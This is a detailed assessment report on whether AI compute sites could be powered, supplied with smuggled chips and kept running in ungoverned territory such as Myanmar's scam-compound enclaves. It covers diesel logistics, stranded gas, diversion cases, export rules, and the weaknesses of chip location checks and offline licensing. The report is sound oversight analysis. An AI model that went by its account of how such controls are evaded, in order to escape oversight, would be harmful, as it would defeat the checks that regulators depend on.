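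At the end of 2022, Myanmar's generating capacity was 26% below the record load its grid had carried in May 2021. That record was 3,997 megawatts, according to *Myanmar Energy Sector Update*, a World Bank study (Myint, Seong and colleagues, 2024). *In Myanmar, Solar Power Isn't Just About Being Green* (Kyi and Wachpanich, 2024) cites World Bank data showing a 59% fall in capacity, from 7,179 megawatts before the 2021 coup to 2,964 at the end of 2022. The 59% almost certainly compares the rated capacity of all the power stations with what they could actually deliver, which would overstate the fall.

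The decline continued after 2022. By early 2024, operational capacity had fallen back to its level of 2015/16, when the grid generated 1,800 megawatts on average. Xinhua's *Myanmar begins rotational power distribution amid rising dry-season demand* (2026) describes the nationwide rotating power cuts that began on 5 October 2026 but gives no newer total. A fair working range for today is 2,000 to 3,000 megawatts. DVB reported that a deputy minister told parliament in November that people could expect regular electricity only around 2035 or 2045.

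Counting rated capacity as firm power is the most common mistake in judging a site's supply. In 2020/21, before the worst of the crisis, Myanmar's power stations were rated at a combined 6,830 megawatts but generated only 2,700 on average, or 40%. Dams run low in the dry season, and the largest one works at only 40–60% of its rating. VPower, a Hong Kong company, had 1,310 megawatts of gas plants in early 2021 but only 109 in 2023, after the falling currency and expensive imported gas made it shut most of them. A new 135-megawatt plant on the coast stopped after a few months, partly because sanctions kept the turbine's manufacturer from sending engineers and spare parts.

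### Why lines and outages limit a site first

A power station sends electricity at high voltage to a substation, which lowers the voltage for local lines. A site can draw only as much power as the lowest-capacity part of that chain can carry. Petchkaew reports in *The world's cyber scam hub in Myanmar gets even dirtier* that Shwe Kokko had an 8-megawatt supply, about to grow to 10, before Thailand cut its power. A 20-megawatt site could not have run on that supply even if the rest of the town had used no electricity, no matter how much power Thailand and Myanmar generated.

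The largest reference site, at 20 megawatts, would need its own high-voltage line and substation. At 22,000 volts, a common voltage for rural lines, it would draw about 525 amperes, which is more than most such lines can carry. The 1-megawatt site would draw only 26 amperes and need a transformer of the size a factory uses. The 100-kilowatt site can share a village's transformer.

Power lines are also easy to attack. Kyi and Wachpanich report that Myanmar's electricity ministry counted 229 attacks on power plants and lines between February 2021 and April 2023, or about nine a month. Three hydropower plants on the Baluchaung river, with a combined capacity of 243 megawatts, lost their connection to the national grid when fighting destroyed the lines. Two of the plants now produce nothing, and Myint and colleagues think the third runs occasionally for local users. An AI site beside a disconnected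 plant might be able to use power that nobody else could, but engineers struggle to reach these plants for maintenance.

One exception is Shweli 1, a 600-megawatt dam near the Chinese border, in territory held by ethnic armed groups. It was still generating at full capacity in early 2024. But Chinese operators run it remotely from their side of the border, so China could switch off the best power supply in militia territory.

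Outages affect every site on the grid, whatever its size. Yangon, Myanmar's largest city, had no power for at least eight hours a day in 2024, so chips there that relied on the grid alone would have stood idle at least a third of the time. Cuts can also come without warning. The ministry says that an imbalance between supply and demand could trip power plants and black out the whole country. When power returns to a district, household batteries and appliances all draw current at once, and the surge can cut it off again. Backup has to cover a site's full load during a cut, so a weak grid saves fuel but doesn't remove the need for generators.

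### Diesel for the three reference sites

A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a good generator turns 35–40% of it into electricity. It therefore burns 0.25 to 0.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. With a middle value of 0.27,

litres per day = firm power in kilowatts × 24 × 0.27.

Petchkaew interviewed a smuggler who bought diesel in Thailand for about $1 a litre and could sell it across the river for up to $2.50. The table uses these two prices and assumes road tankers that hold 30,000 litres.

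| Firm power | Diesel per day | Tankers | Fuel per year at $1 a litre | Fuel per year at $2.50 a litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts | 650 litres | one every 46 days | $240,000 | $590,000 |
| 1 megawatt | 6,500 litres | one every 5 days | $2.4 million | $5.9 million |
| 20 megawatts | 130,000 litres | more than 4 a day | $47 million | $118 million |

Electricity therefore costs 27 to 68 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting the cost of buying and maintaining the generators. Thai police caught the smuggler with thirty barrels. If these were ordinary 200-litre drums, the fuel in them would have run the 1-megawatt site for most of a day and the 20-megawatt site for just over an hour.

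Prices can rise much further in a shortage. In February 2025, fuel reached 10,000 kyat a litre in Myawaddy and almost 20,000 in Shwe Kokko before it sold out, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta blocks fuel to eastern border scam center town* (2025). That is about $5 and $10 at the official exchange rate, and less at the market rate. The Diplomat's *ASEAN Dithers as Scam Syndicates in Myanmar Bypass Thai Energy Cuts* (2025) cites a source who said smuggled diesel cost 62 baht, or about $2, that same month.

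The war in the Middle East brought another shock in 2026. Myanmar's national average diesel price peaked in April at 112% above its pre-war level and was still 34% above it at the end of June, according to *The Iran War and Rising Fuel and Fertilizer Prices* (Masias, Minten and colleagues, 2026). Prices rose more where there were local shortages. In the provincial capitals of Sittwe and Myitkyina, diesel reached nearly five times its earlier price, according to Mercy Corps' *From Hormuz to the Frontlines of Hunger* (2026).

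Diesel power is competitive with Myanmar's grid at official pump prices, but few buyers can get much diesel at those prices. DVB gives a February 2026 price of 2,450 kyat a litre, or 660 kyat per kilowatt-hour. With the 34% increase, it would have been about 890 in June. Large industrial customers pay 900 kyat per kilowatt-hour for grid power and 600 at night, according to Xinhua's *Myanmar introduces discounted nighttime electricity tariffs for large industries* (2026). A farmer told DVB that after queuing for two days he could sometimes buy only five or six litres, and that the black market charged 12,000 kyat a litre. At that price, diesel power costs about 3,200 kyat per kilowatt-hour.

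### What the compounds found when they switched

The scam compounds have twice relied on diesel at scale after Thailand cut their power. In Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar's cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown*, a Thai soldier says the compounds looked inactive by day for weeks after the first cut, in June 2023, but their lights came on at night. After the wider cut of February 2025, a spokesman for the militia that protects many of them told Petchkaew that all the scam operations had switched to generators.

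A worker at Yulong Bay Park, a compound near Myawaddy, said it had more than a hundred generators. Those in the living quarters stopped from 5 to 8 every morning for refuelling and maintenance, while at the offices rows of large generators took turns so that the power never went off. An AI site would need the same arrangement, and it shows why the ratings of a site's generators add up to much more than its firm power:

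firm power = (generators − spares) × rating × sustainable load.

Petchkaew saw 450-kVA generators in residential areas. A kVA rating is based on voltage multiplied by current, and a generator of that size delivers at most about 360 kilowatts of usable power. At 75% load, which suits continuous work, it delivers 270 kilowatts. A 1-megawatt site would need six generators, with four running, one under maintenance and one in reserve. Their combined rated capacity would be 2.2 megawatts.

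A worker in Shwe Kokko made a larger claim, that one big business had more than a hundred generators, apparently rated above 800 kVA. A hundred of these could deliver 64 megawatts, eight times the town's earlier grid supply, and would burn about 415,000 litres of fuel a day at full load. Either the worker exaggerated or most of the generators stood idle.

Petchkaew also writes that a 450-kVA generator can run for over 30 hours at 75% load on its built-in tank of 200–250 litres. This is impossible, because the generator would have to get more than 30 kilowatt-hours from each litre of diesel, which contains only 10. The tank would last a little over three hours. An assessor who relied on the published figure would underestimate the fuel deliveries a site needs by a factor of about ten.

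Generators proved easier to get than fuel, because a generator has to cross the border only once, while fuel has to arrive every few days or weeks for as long as the site runs. The Phnom Penh Post reported that Thailand banned exports of generators, batteries, inverters and solar panels to Myanmar, but a Thai business leader told Petchkaew that the compounds' generators came from China and other countries anyway. Further north, Peng (2026), in *Checkpoints, conflict and scam logistics*, reports that generators kept moving from China into Wa State, an autonomous zone in Myanmar, during the pandemic, when people could hardly cross the border.

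In February 2025 Thailand and Myanmar's military government both blocked fuel shipments to Myawaddy, and nearly every filling station there closed, according to Myanmar Now's *Thai, Myanmar authorities target scam centres near Myawaddy by cutting off fuel*. Smugglers then diverted diesel from Mawlamyine and Thaton, two towns farther inside Myanmar, which caused a shortage in Mawlamyine, according to Burma News International's *Illegal Fuel Smuggling to Payathonzu and Myawaddy Causes Diesel Shortage in Mawlamyine*. More diesel came across the river from Thailand. Residents say in Radio Free Asia's *Thailand's power and fuel cuts hurting ordinary Myanmar residents* (2025) that the blockade hurt ordinary people more than it hurt the scam gangs.

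The compounds paid more and kept working, but their supply stayed fragile. Justice For Myanmar notes that bringing fuel from the interior requires a constant flow of trucks through conflict areas, with payoffs along the way. In March 2026, a new Thai export ban and the global price shock closed all the major filling stations in Myawaddy by midday on a single day, according to Mizzima's *Fuel shortages paralyze Myawaddy and Tachilek* (2026). A 100-kilowatt site could have run through three months of such shortages on two tankers of stored diesel, while the 20-megawatt site would have needed almost 12 million litres.

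### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power needs no deliveries once the equipment is in place, but it needs a lot of land. The panel area for a site is

area = energy per day / (sunlight per square metre × panel efficiency × system efficiency).

Myint and colleagues put the best sunlight in Myanmar at 6.6 kilowatt-hours per square metre a day, in the dry centre of the country. Myawaddy is much wetter, and 3.5 is a reasonable assumption for its rainy season. With panels that convert 21% of the sunlight and a system that loses a fifth of the result, the 1-megawatt site needs

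24,000 / (3.5 × 0.21 × 0.8) ≈ 41,000 square metres,

or nearly six football pitches. The dry centre would require only about 22,000. The panels for Myawaddy would have a rated maximum of 8.6 megawatts, so here the error of counting rated capacity as firm power would be almost ninefold.

Myanmar's solar plants generate from about 7 in the morning until 5 or 6 in the evening, so batteries have to power the site for up to 14 hours. This takes about 16 megawatt-hours of storage, allowing for losses. A reserve for one day without useful sun raises the total to 40 megawatt-hours, and the batteries would fill about nine shipping containers.

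The system would cost about $15 million, assuming prices of $0.80 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. Diesel for the same site costs $2.4–5.9 million a year, so the fuel savings would cover the cost of solar in two and a half to six years. An operator who expects a raid within that time would do better with diesel. Using panels by day and diesel by night would be a cheaper compromise and save perhaps a third of the fuel.

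A 20-megawatt site would need 82 hectares of panels and about twice that area of land, which is more than many of the larger scam compounds cover. On the earlier assumptions about floor area, all the compounds around Myawaddy have about 750,000 square metres of roof between them. Panels covering all of it would supply 18 megawatts in the rainy season, less than this one site would need.

Solar power has spread in Myawaddy on a much smaller scale. A rescue worker there told The Japan Times in November 2025 that three out of four people relied on panels, and that hospitals and some offices had installed them after Thailand cut the power. The compounds apparently had not adopted solar by March 2025, when Justice For Myanmar found no rooftop panels on them in satellite images.

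Household equipment like this could run one slow agent. A desktop that draws 300 watts needs about 12 square metres of panels in the rainy season and a battery of 5 to 10 kilowatt-hours. Larger batteries are harder to bring into a war zone. Kyi and Wachpanich write that soldiers in some districts confiscate panels at checkpoints, and that batteries are risky to carry because they resemble military equipment.

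### Gas from oil wells

Oil wells usually bring up natural gas along with the oil. Where no pipeline can take the gas to a buyer, the operator often burns it in an open flame, which the industry calls flaring. An AI site could use this gas to generate electricity instead, and would then need neither a grid nor fuel trucks. Equipment at the well separates the gas from oil and water and removes corrosive compounds. An engine then burns the gas to drive a generator, and a short cable carries the power to the computers.

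Companies flared 167 billion cubic metres of gas in 2025, according to the World Bank (2026). Nine countries, including Libya, Iraq, Nigeria and Venezuela, accounted for more than four-fifths of it. A year's flared gas could generate about 750 billion kilowatt-hours, according to the World Bank's *Gas Flaring and Methane Overview*, but only if large modern power stations burned it, since that requires roughly 4.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) gives four billion kilowatt-hours, which must be a mistake, since it is less than 1% of the *Overview*'s figure.

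Small engines at a well generate about 3.5 kilowatt-hours from a cubic metre of gas. At that rate, the 1-megawatt site needs about 6,900 cubic metres a day and the 20-megawatt site about 137,000. Satellites detect around 10,000 flares a year by their heat, according to the World Bank's *Global Flaring and Methane Reduction Partnership (GFMR)*. The average flare therefore burns enough gas to generate nearly 7 megawatts, though a few very large flares raise the average.

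*Russia, Iran lead surge in gas flaring* (Anyaogu, 2026) reports World Bank data showing that Nigeria flared 6.6 billion cubic metres of gas in 2025, and that Nigeria, Libya and Algeria together flared more than 25 billion. With small engines, Nigeria's flared gas could supply about 2,600 megawatts around the clock, and the three countries' total could supply about 10,000. Nigeria's regulator metered 6.08 billion cubic metres, 8% less than the World Bank's satellite estimate, so the figures are fairly reliable.

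The main obstacle is access to the gas. Gas flows only while somebody is producing oil, which takes crews, spare parts and a buyer. Whoever runs the field can also shut off the gas. In Libya, companies linked to the state-owned National Oil Corporation run most fields, even where militias control the surrounding land. The corporation says its affiliates cut flaring by 100 million cubic feet a day in 2025 (Libya Update, *The National Oil Corporation reduces the burning of 100 million cubic feet*, 2026). That gas could have supplied about 410 megawatts. One field, North Al-Duffa, accounted for a fifth of the reduction, or more than 80 megawatts.

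Libya's flaring in 2025 was nevertheless the highest since the early years after Muammar Gaddafi's fall, according to RUSI's *North Africa's Flaring Problem is Europe's Gas Opportunity*, so plenty of gas remains. The commentary suggests using it for data centers or cryptocurrency mining. A field's operator could sell the gas to a legal customer, and would have little reason to risk its oil business for a secret one. A secret customer is more likely to get gas where an armed group has taken over a working field, or where a local manager sells it without telling head office. In either case, an assessor should look for the customer's agreement with the people who run the wells.

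### When expensive power matters

One H100-equivalent uses about 13,100 kilowatt-hours a year at 1.5 kilowatts. The table compares the cost of that electricity with the hardware's $32,000 cost.

| Source of power | Price per kilowatt-hour | Cost per H100-equivalent per year | Share of the hardware's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American grid power | $0.16 | $2,100 | 7% |
| Diesel at $1 a litre | $0.27 | $3,500 | 11% |
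| Diesel at $2.50 a litre | $0.68 | $8,900 | 28% |
| Fuel at $10 a litre, as in Shwe Kokko in February 2025 | $2.70 | $35,500 | 111% |

If the chips last four years, they lose about $8,000 in value a year. Smuggled diesel at $2.50 a litre would roughly double the cost of running them, which an operator with valuable work could afford. On the newest chips, the 100-kilowatt site could run about 1,900 agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its fuel would cost $650–1,600 a day, or less than a dollar per agent. By comparison, one of the scam workers Petchkaew interviewed earned $800 a month, or about $27 a day.

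Expensive power matters much more for cheap or old hardware. Running a $1,500 mining machine on diesel would cost about $8,300 a year even at the Thai price. Matching the computing of one H100 with A100s takes about 2.8 kilowatts, which would cost $16,600 a year in diesel at $2.50 a litre. An operator who collects scrapped chips therefore needs a cheap grid or stranded gas.

Larger sites need more fuel deliveries, though the ratio of fuel cost to chip cost is the same at every size. An operator that can afford $430 million of chips for a 20-megawatt site can also afford $118 million a year for diesel, but it would still have to get more than 1,500 tankers a year past checkpoints and export bans.

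### Which activities each source could carry

For long jobs, the assessor can convert the energy needed into tanker loads of fuel. Matching the training compute of Kimi K2.5 at the 1-megawatt site would take eight months and about 52 tankers. A run of GPT-4's size at the 20-megawatt site would take 45 days and about 194 tankers, with fuel costing $6–15 million. Grok 4's training used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to about 2,800 tankers.

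| Source | Firm power it could plausibly supply | Activities | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grid alone | None | Adapting a model, or training that saves its progress often | Hours at a time |
| Weak grid with diesel backup | 100 kilowatts to 1 megawatt in many towns, 20 megawatts only near a major substation | One copy, thousands of agents, adaptation; training at an earlier frontier level near a major substation | Years, if the authorities tolerate the connection |
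| Diesel alone, up to 1 megawatt | 100 kilowatts to 1 megawatt | One copy, thousands of agents, adaptation | Years at 100 kilowatts, probably months at 1 megawatt before a blockade interrupts it |
| Diesel alone, 20 megawatts | 20 megawatts, with several tankers a day | One training run at an earlier frontier level | Weeks |
| Solar with batteries | A few hundred watts to 1 megawatt | One copy, thousands of agents, adaptation | Years, if nobody seizes the equipment |
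| Stranded gas | 1 to 20 megawatts, more at a few large fields | Everything up to training at an earlier frontier level | As long as the oil flows and the field's operator agrees |

None of these power sources could support today's frontier AI training in ungoverned territory. Away from a major substation, gas is the only source that could plausibly keep a 20-megawatt site running for more than a few months. An assessor who hears of such a site should find out how far it is from a working oil field and who operates the wells.

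## Estimate how many advanced chips could reach the site

A gas field could supply 20 megawatts, but the operator would still have to bring in thousands of accelerators. Chips are the most constrained part of a site's supply because nearly all advanced accelerators pass through the same few companies, while many sellers offer diesel and generators.

### Where the chips come from

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, it also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible today, so a site in ungoverned territory can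 only use chips diverted from the ordinary market.

Chip sales are also concentrated among a few companies. Nvidia often sells through server builders such as Supermicro and Dell, and its five largest customers account for slightly over half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI. Most known diversion involves smaller buyers. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative to American designs, but Epoch AI has seen no evidence of significant sales outside China.

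### US export rules in late 2026

The United States requires a license to send advanced AI chips to many countries, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. An interim final rule, which applies while the government collects comments, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule restores license requirements for countries on three lists, called D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo, including Myanmar and Libya. Georgia, which claims Abkhazia, and Moldova, which claims Transnistria, have long been on D:1. A legal sale to any of the enclaves and breakaway regions discussed so far would therefore need a license that an unrecognised authority has little chance of getting.

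The rule also adds Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, which the government considers unusually likely to be transit points for diverted chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Of these countries, Thailand matters most for Myawaddy, because most of the compounds' supplies have come from there. The license requirement also covers transfers within a country, so it applies when chips already in Thailand change hands.

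The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide but which the government never enforced. It also restricts sales to data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies from embargoed countries.

A militia will not apply for a license, so the rules work only through the companies and governments further up the supply chain. In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. These measures could do great harm to Thailand but almost none to the Karen militias.

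### How many chips reached China despite the rules

The best evidence on diversion is about China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method added up the alleged cases, about 280,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 10–80%, with a median of 25%. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold, which gave 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both methods rely partly on the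 same news investigations.

Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how countries record trade do not easily explain a gap of more than $3 billion.

The table shows how much of the reference sites' capacity the chips in some of these cases would use. We assume eight accelerators per B300 server and 2.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the older A100s.

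| Case | Quantity investigators allege | H100-equivalents | Reference sites it could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 chips, worth $2.5 billion | 141,000 | ten of 20 megawatts |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips, worth about $1.7 billion | 111,000 | eight of 20 megawatts |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 | two or three of 1 megawatt |
| Taiwanese indictment | 74 B300 servers | about 1,400 | one and a half of 1 megawatt |
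| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | 126 | three or four of 100 kilowatts |

The largest case began in March 2026 with the indictment of three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifically identifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, which would still be enough for two of the 20-megawatt sites. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in November. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia.

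Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as weaker evidence than an indictment and allows that none of them may have reached China. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a defendant to the Supermicro case and alleged that some of the diversion was done for Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). The new charge makes it more likely that Megaspeed was involved, but it also means that the two largest cases may overlap, so adding them could count some chips twice.

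The Hao Global figure of 1,776 is the most reliable from the American cases because it comes from a plea deal. Federal authorities have also arrested a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

### Would the same trade reach an enclave?

These cases show that thousands of accelerators can leave the legal market before anyone stops them. They are weaker evidence about where else the chips could go, because China has a large market for them and no enclave does. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings for servers advertised about 1,200 GPUs each on average, though CNAS warns that the data are probably unreliable. Selling these chips is legal within China, so a broker can buy a large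 batch without knowing who will buy it from them. A broker who brought the same batch to Myawaddy would depend on one or two customers and would have nobody else to sell to if they refused to pay.

Chinese buyers also have places to install the chips. One broker told reporters about a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical-appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Such organisations have engineers, server rooms and suppliers, while the compounds around Myawaddy are known mainly for offices and dormitories.

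A small enclave site is more plausible. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s, so an enclave that wanted a single server would need only one such shipment. Southeast Asia already has a trade in these shipments, and many scam companies have Chinese owners who may know people in that trade.

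*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) names Russia as a destination alongside China, and *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Supermicro had an earlier export-control case involving Iran. China, Russia and Iran are all strong states with industries of their own.

None of these investigations documents a delivery of AI servers to an enclave. That is only weak evidence that there have been none, because Epoch AI and C4ADS were looking for chips bound for China. An assessor can estimate how much the absence of a known case is worth. If investigators detect a share d of deliveries, the chance that n deliveries all go unnoticed is

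(1 − d)^n.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 25% of the computing capacity smuggled to China has been detected. If each delivery to an enclave had the same chance of detection, ten deliveries would all escape notice only about 6% of the time. But journalists and prosecutors have searched hard for smuggling to China, and they may detect a smaller share of deliveries to enclaves. If they detect 5%, ten deliveries would all escape notice 60% of the time. The lack of a known case is therefore evidence against a regular trade, but not against the delivery of a few servers.

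### How many chips are unaccounted for

The world's stock of AI chips sets an outer limit. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to unnamed owners in China and 3.36 million are in a category called "Other". They expect researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million with no known owner.

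Epoch AI's "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories, so none of these numbers is an estimate of hidden chips. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centers, more than forty times the power of the largest reference site. Epoch AI doesn't list such owners separately because it lacks good enough data on their purchases.

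Epoch AI calculates the "Other" category by subtracting known owners' chips from total sales, so errors in those figures carry over into it. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips. The correction removed about one million H100-equivalents from "Other", 75 times as many as the largest reference site could power.

Smuggling to China probably accounts for much of the million chips with no known owner. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled there. These chips are hidden from American regulators, but they are in a strong state rather than an enclave.

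The untraced chips are an upper limit on hidden stock only if the traced ones are where their owners say they are. Epoch AI infers ownership from sales, company statements and analysts' estimates, and it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. A company can own a chip on paper after the chip has gone elsewhere, as prosecutors allege happened in the cases above.

The limit is far too high to rule out a particular site. The 20-megawatt site's 13,000 H100-equivalents would be about 1% of a million chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs data since 2022 to place 72% of the world's AI computing in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18%, in all other countries, is still several million chips. An enclave is limited instead by its money and its access to sellers.

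### What the chips would cost

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled data centers in ten countries and found that computing equipment costs about the same worldwide and makes up most of the price of a data center. Cheap land and labor in an enclave would therefore save an operator little.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In three of its cases from 2024 and 2025, chips resold for about $50,000 each, compared with about $25,000 for a legally sold H100. The table applies this markup to Epoch AI's price of $30 billion per gigawatt of server power and compares the result with Shwe Kokko's estimated annual profit of $192 million.

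| Firm power | H100-equivalents | Hardware at ordinary prices | Hardware with the markup | Compared with Shwe Kokko's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts | 67 | $2.1 million | $3.2–4.3 million | about 2% |
| 1 megawatt | 670 | $21 million | $32–43 million | 17–22% |
| 20 megawatts | 13,000 | $430 million | $640–860 million | 3.3–4.5 times as much |

At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the totals are $3.4 million, $34 million and $650 million, all within these ranges. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar. The Supermicro servers, about half of them with B200s, cost roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent before any markup. At that price, the largest site's chips would cost $350–460 million with the markup, which is still about two years' profit.

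These comparisons overstate what the enclave could afford, since the militia reportedly gets only half the profit. That half, $96 million a year, would pay for the 1-megawatt site in four or five months. At the prices in the table, the militia would need seven to nine years to pay for the 20-megawatt site. Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, so if it bought them gradually, the first would be obsolete before the last arrived.

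Individual scam companies could also afford a small site. An investigation cited by Justice For Myanmar found that one company at KK Park had taken more than $100 million from victims in under two years, or about $1 million a week before costs. A server with eight B300s could run about 380 agents and would cost $630,000–840,000 with the markup, less than the company took in a week.

Money is therefore no obstacle to a 100-kilowatt site. A militia or a large developer could afford the 1-megawatt site, but it would need about 50 servers, and the seller would have to trust an armed group with an order of more than $30 million. A compound could neither afford the largest site nor obtain enough chips for it. Only three of the diversion cases Epoch AI lists involve 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and investigators or journalists noticed all three.

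A reasonable working estimate for a rich, well-connected compound is one to ten recent servers, with 50 as the upper end. A higher estimate would need specific evidence, such as a known broker, a payment or a delivery.

### Older chips, consumer hardware and spare parts

Older accelerators are easier to find. If companies replace their chips after three to six years, the H100s sold in 2023 will come onto the second-hand market between 2026 and 2029. A100s are a generation older, but the larger version has as much memory as an H100, so eight can hold the same model as eight H100s, though they run it more slowly. If the 400 A100s in the Janford case were the larger version, they could hold 50 copies of the 4-bit GLM-5.3 and would draw about 350 kilowatts.

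Consumer hardware is even harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming graphics cards out of their analysis, and a control system limited to accelerators would not count them. The best of these cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding GLM-5.3, which takes up 465 gigabytes, would require 15 of them. The cards exchange data much more slowly than the accelerators in a server, so they would serve far fewer agents. But as long as shops sell such cards and desktop computers with large memories, chip controls can at best limit an enclave to a small number of slow agents, not reduce its capacity to zero.

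Spare parts raise the cost of a site that uses smuggled hardware because its operator can't count on the manufacturer for repairs. Myanmar's coastal gas plant stopped because it lacked engineers and parts, and an AI server could fail in the same way. The operator has to buy replacements in advance or smuggle them in later. A 10% reserve would add $3–4 million to the cost of the 1-megawatt site. A site with one server needs a proportionally much larger reserve because the safest spare is a second server, which doubles the price.

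### Location checks on chips

Some researchers propose building location checks into AI chips. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels through optical fibre faster than about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 100 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds.

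Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Servers in several cities can narrow down where it is.

This would help with the main weakness of inspections, which is that inspectors can mistake dummy servers for real ones. In the Supermicro case, inspectors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China. A dummy has no secret key, so it could not pass the check.

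The method can distinguish Malaysia from China more reliably than it can distinguish the two sides of the border at Myawaddy. If a chip responds to a server in Bangkok after 6 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 600 kilometres, which includes Myawaddy and most of Thailand. Even a server in Mae Sot, just across the river, could not be used to distinguish the two towns, because a timing error of a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 10 kilometres. A chip registered to a company in Mae Sot could therefore pass the check from inside a compound in Myawaddy.

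An offline chip can't respond, which would alert the regulator but would not stop the chip from working. Koopmanschap and Barten list a stronger measure, offline licensing, in which a chip needs a regularly renewed digital license to keep running. This could disable a server that no police force can reach. The main objection is that attackers could learn to shut down ordinary data centers by blocking the licenses, or to keep stolen chips running by forging them.

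Both measures depend on security features that older chips lack. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external equipment might monitor such chips, but nobody could install it at a site that inspectors can't enter. Even if manufacturers added location checks to all new accelerators, a militia could still use older chips, millions of which have already been sold, and would have a stronger reason to look for them.

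## Check cooling, hardware failures and repair

An operator who gets accelerators to a site still has to cool and repair them. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and without a way to remove it, the operator has to slow the chips down or switch them off. Parts also fail, and no manufacturer will send an engineer into a militia enclave to replace them.

### How heat leaves a server

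In an air-cooled server, heat flows from each chip into a block of metal fins, and fans blow air through the fins and out of the back. Air conditioners then move the heat outdoors. The airflow a server needs is

air per second = heat / (heat capacity of air × temperature rise).

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. A server with eight B200s gives off about 14 kilowatts, so if the air warms by 15 degrees on its way through, the fans have to move about 0.8 cubic metres a second.

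The newest systems pack their chips too densely for air cooling. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 puts 72 chips into one liquid-cooled rack, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that each chip in the preceding model, the GB200 NVL72, draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. In a GB200 rack, the chips alone therefore give off 86 kilowatts of heat, and air cooling would take nearly 5 cubic metres of air a second through a cabinet about 60 centimetres wide. Pumps instead push liquid through metal plates on the chips, because water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air.

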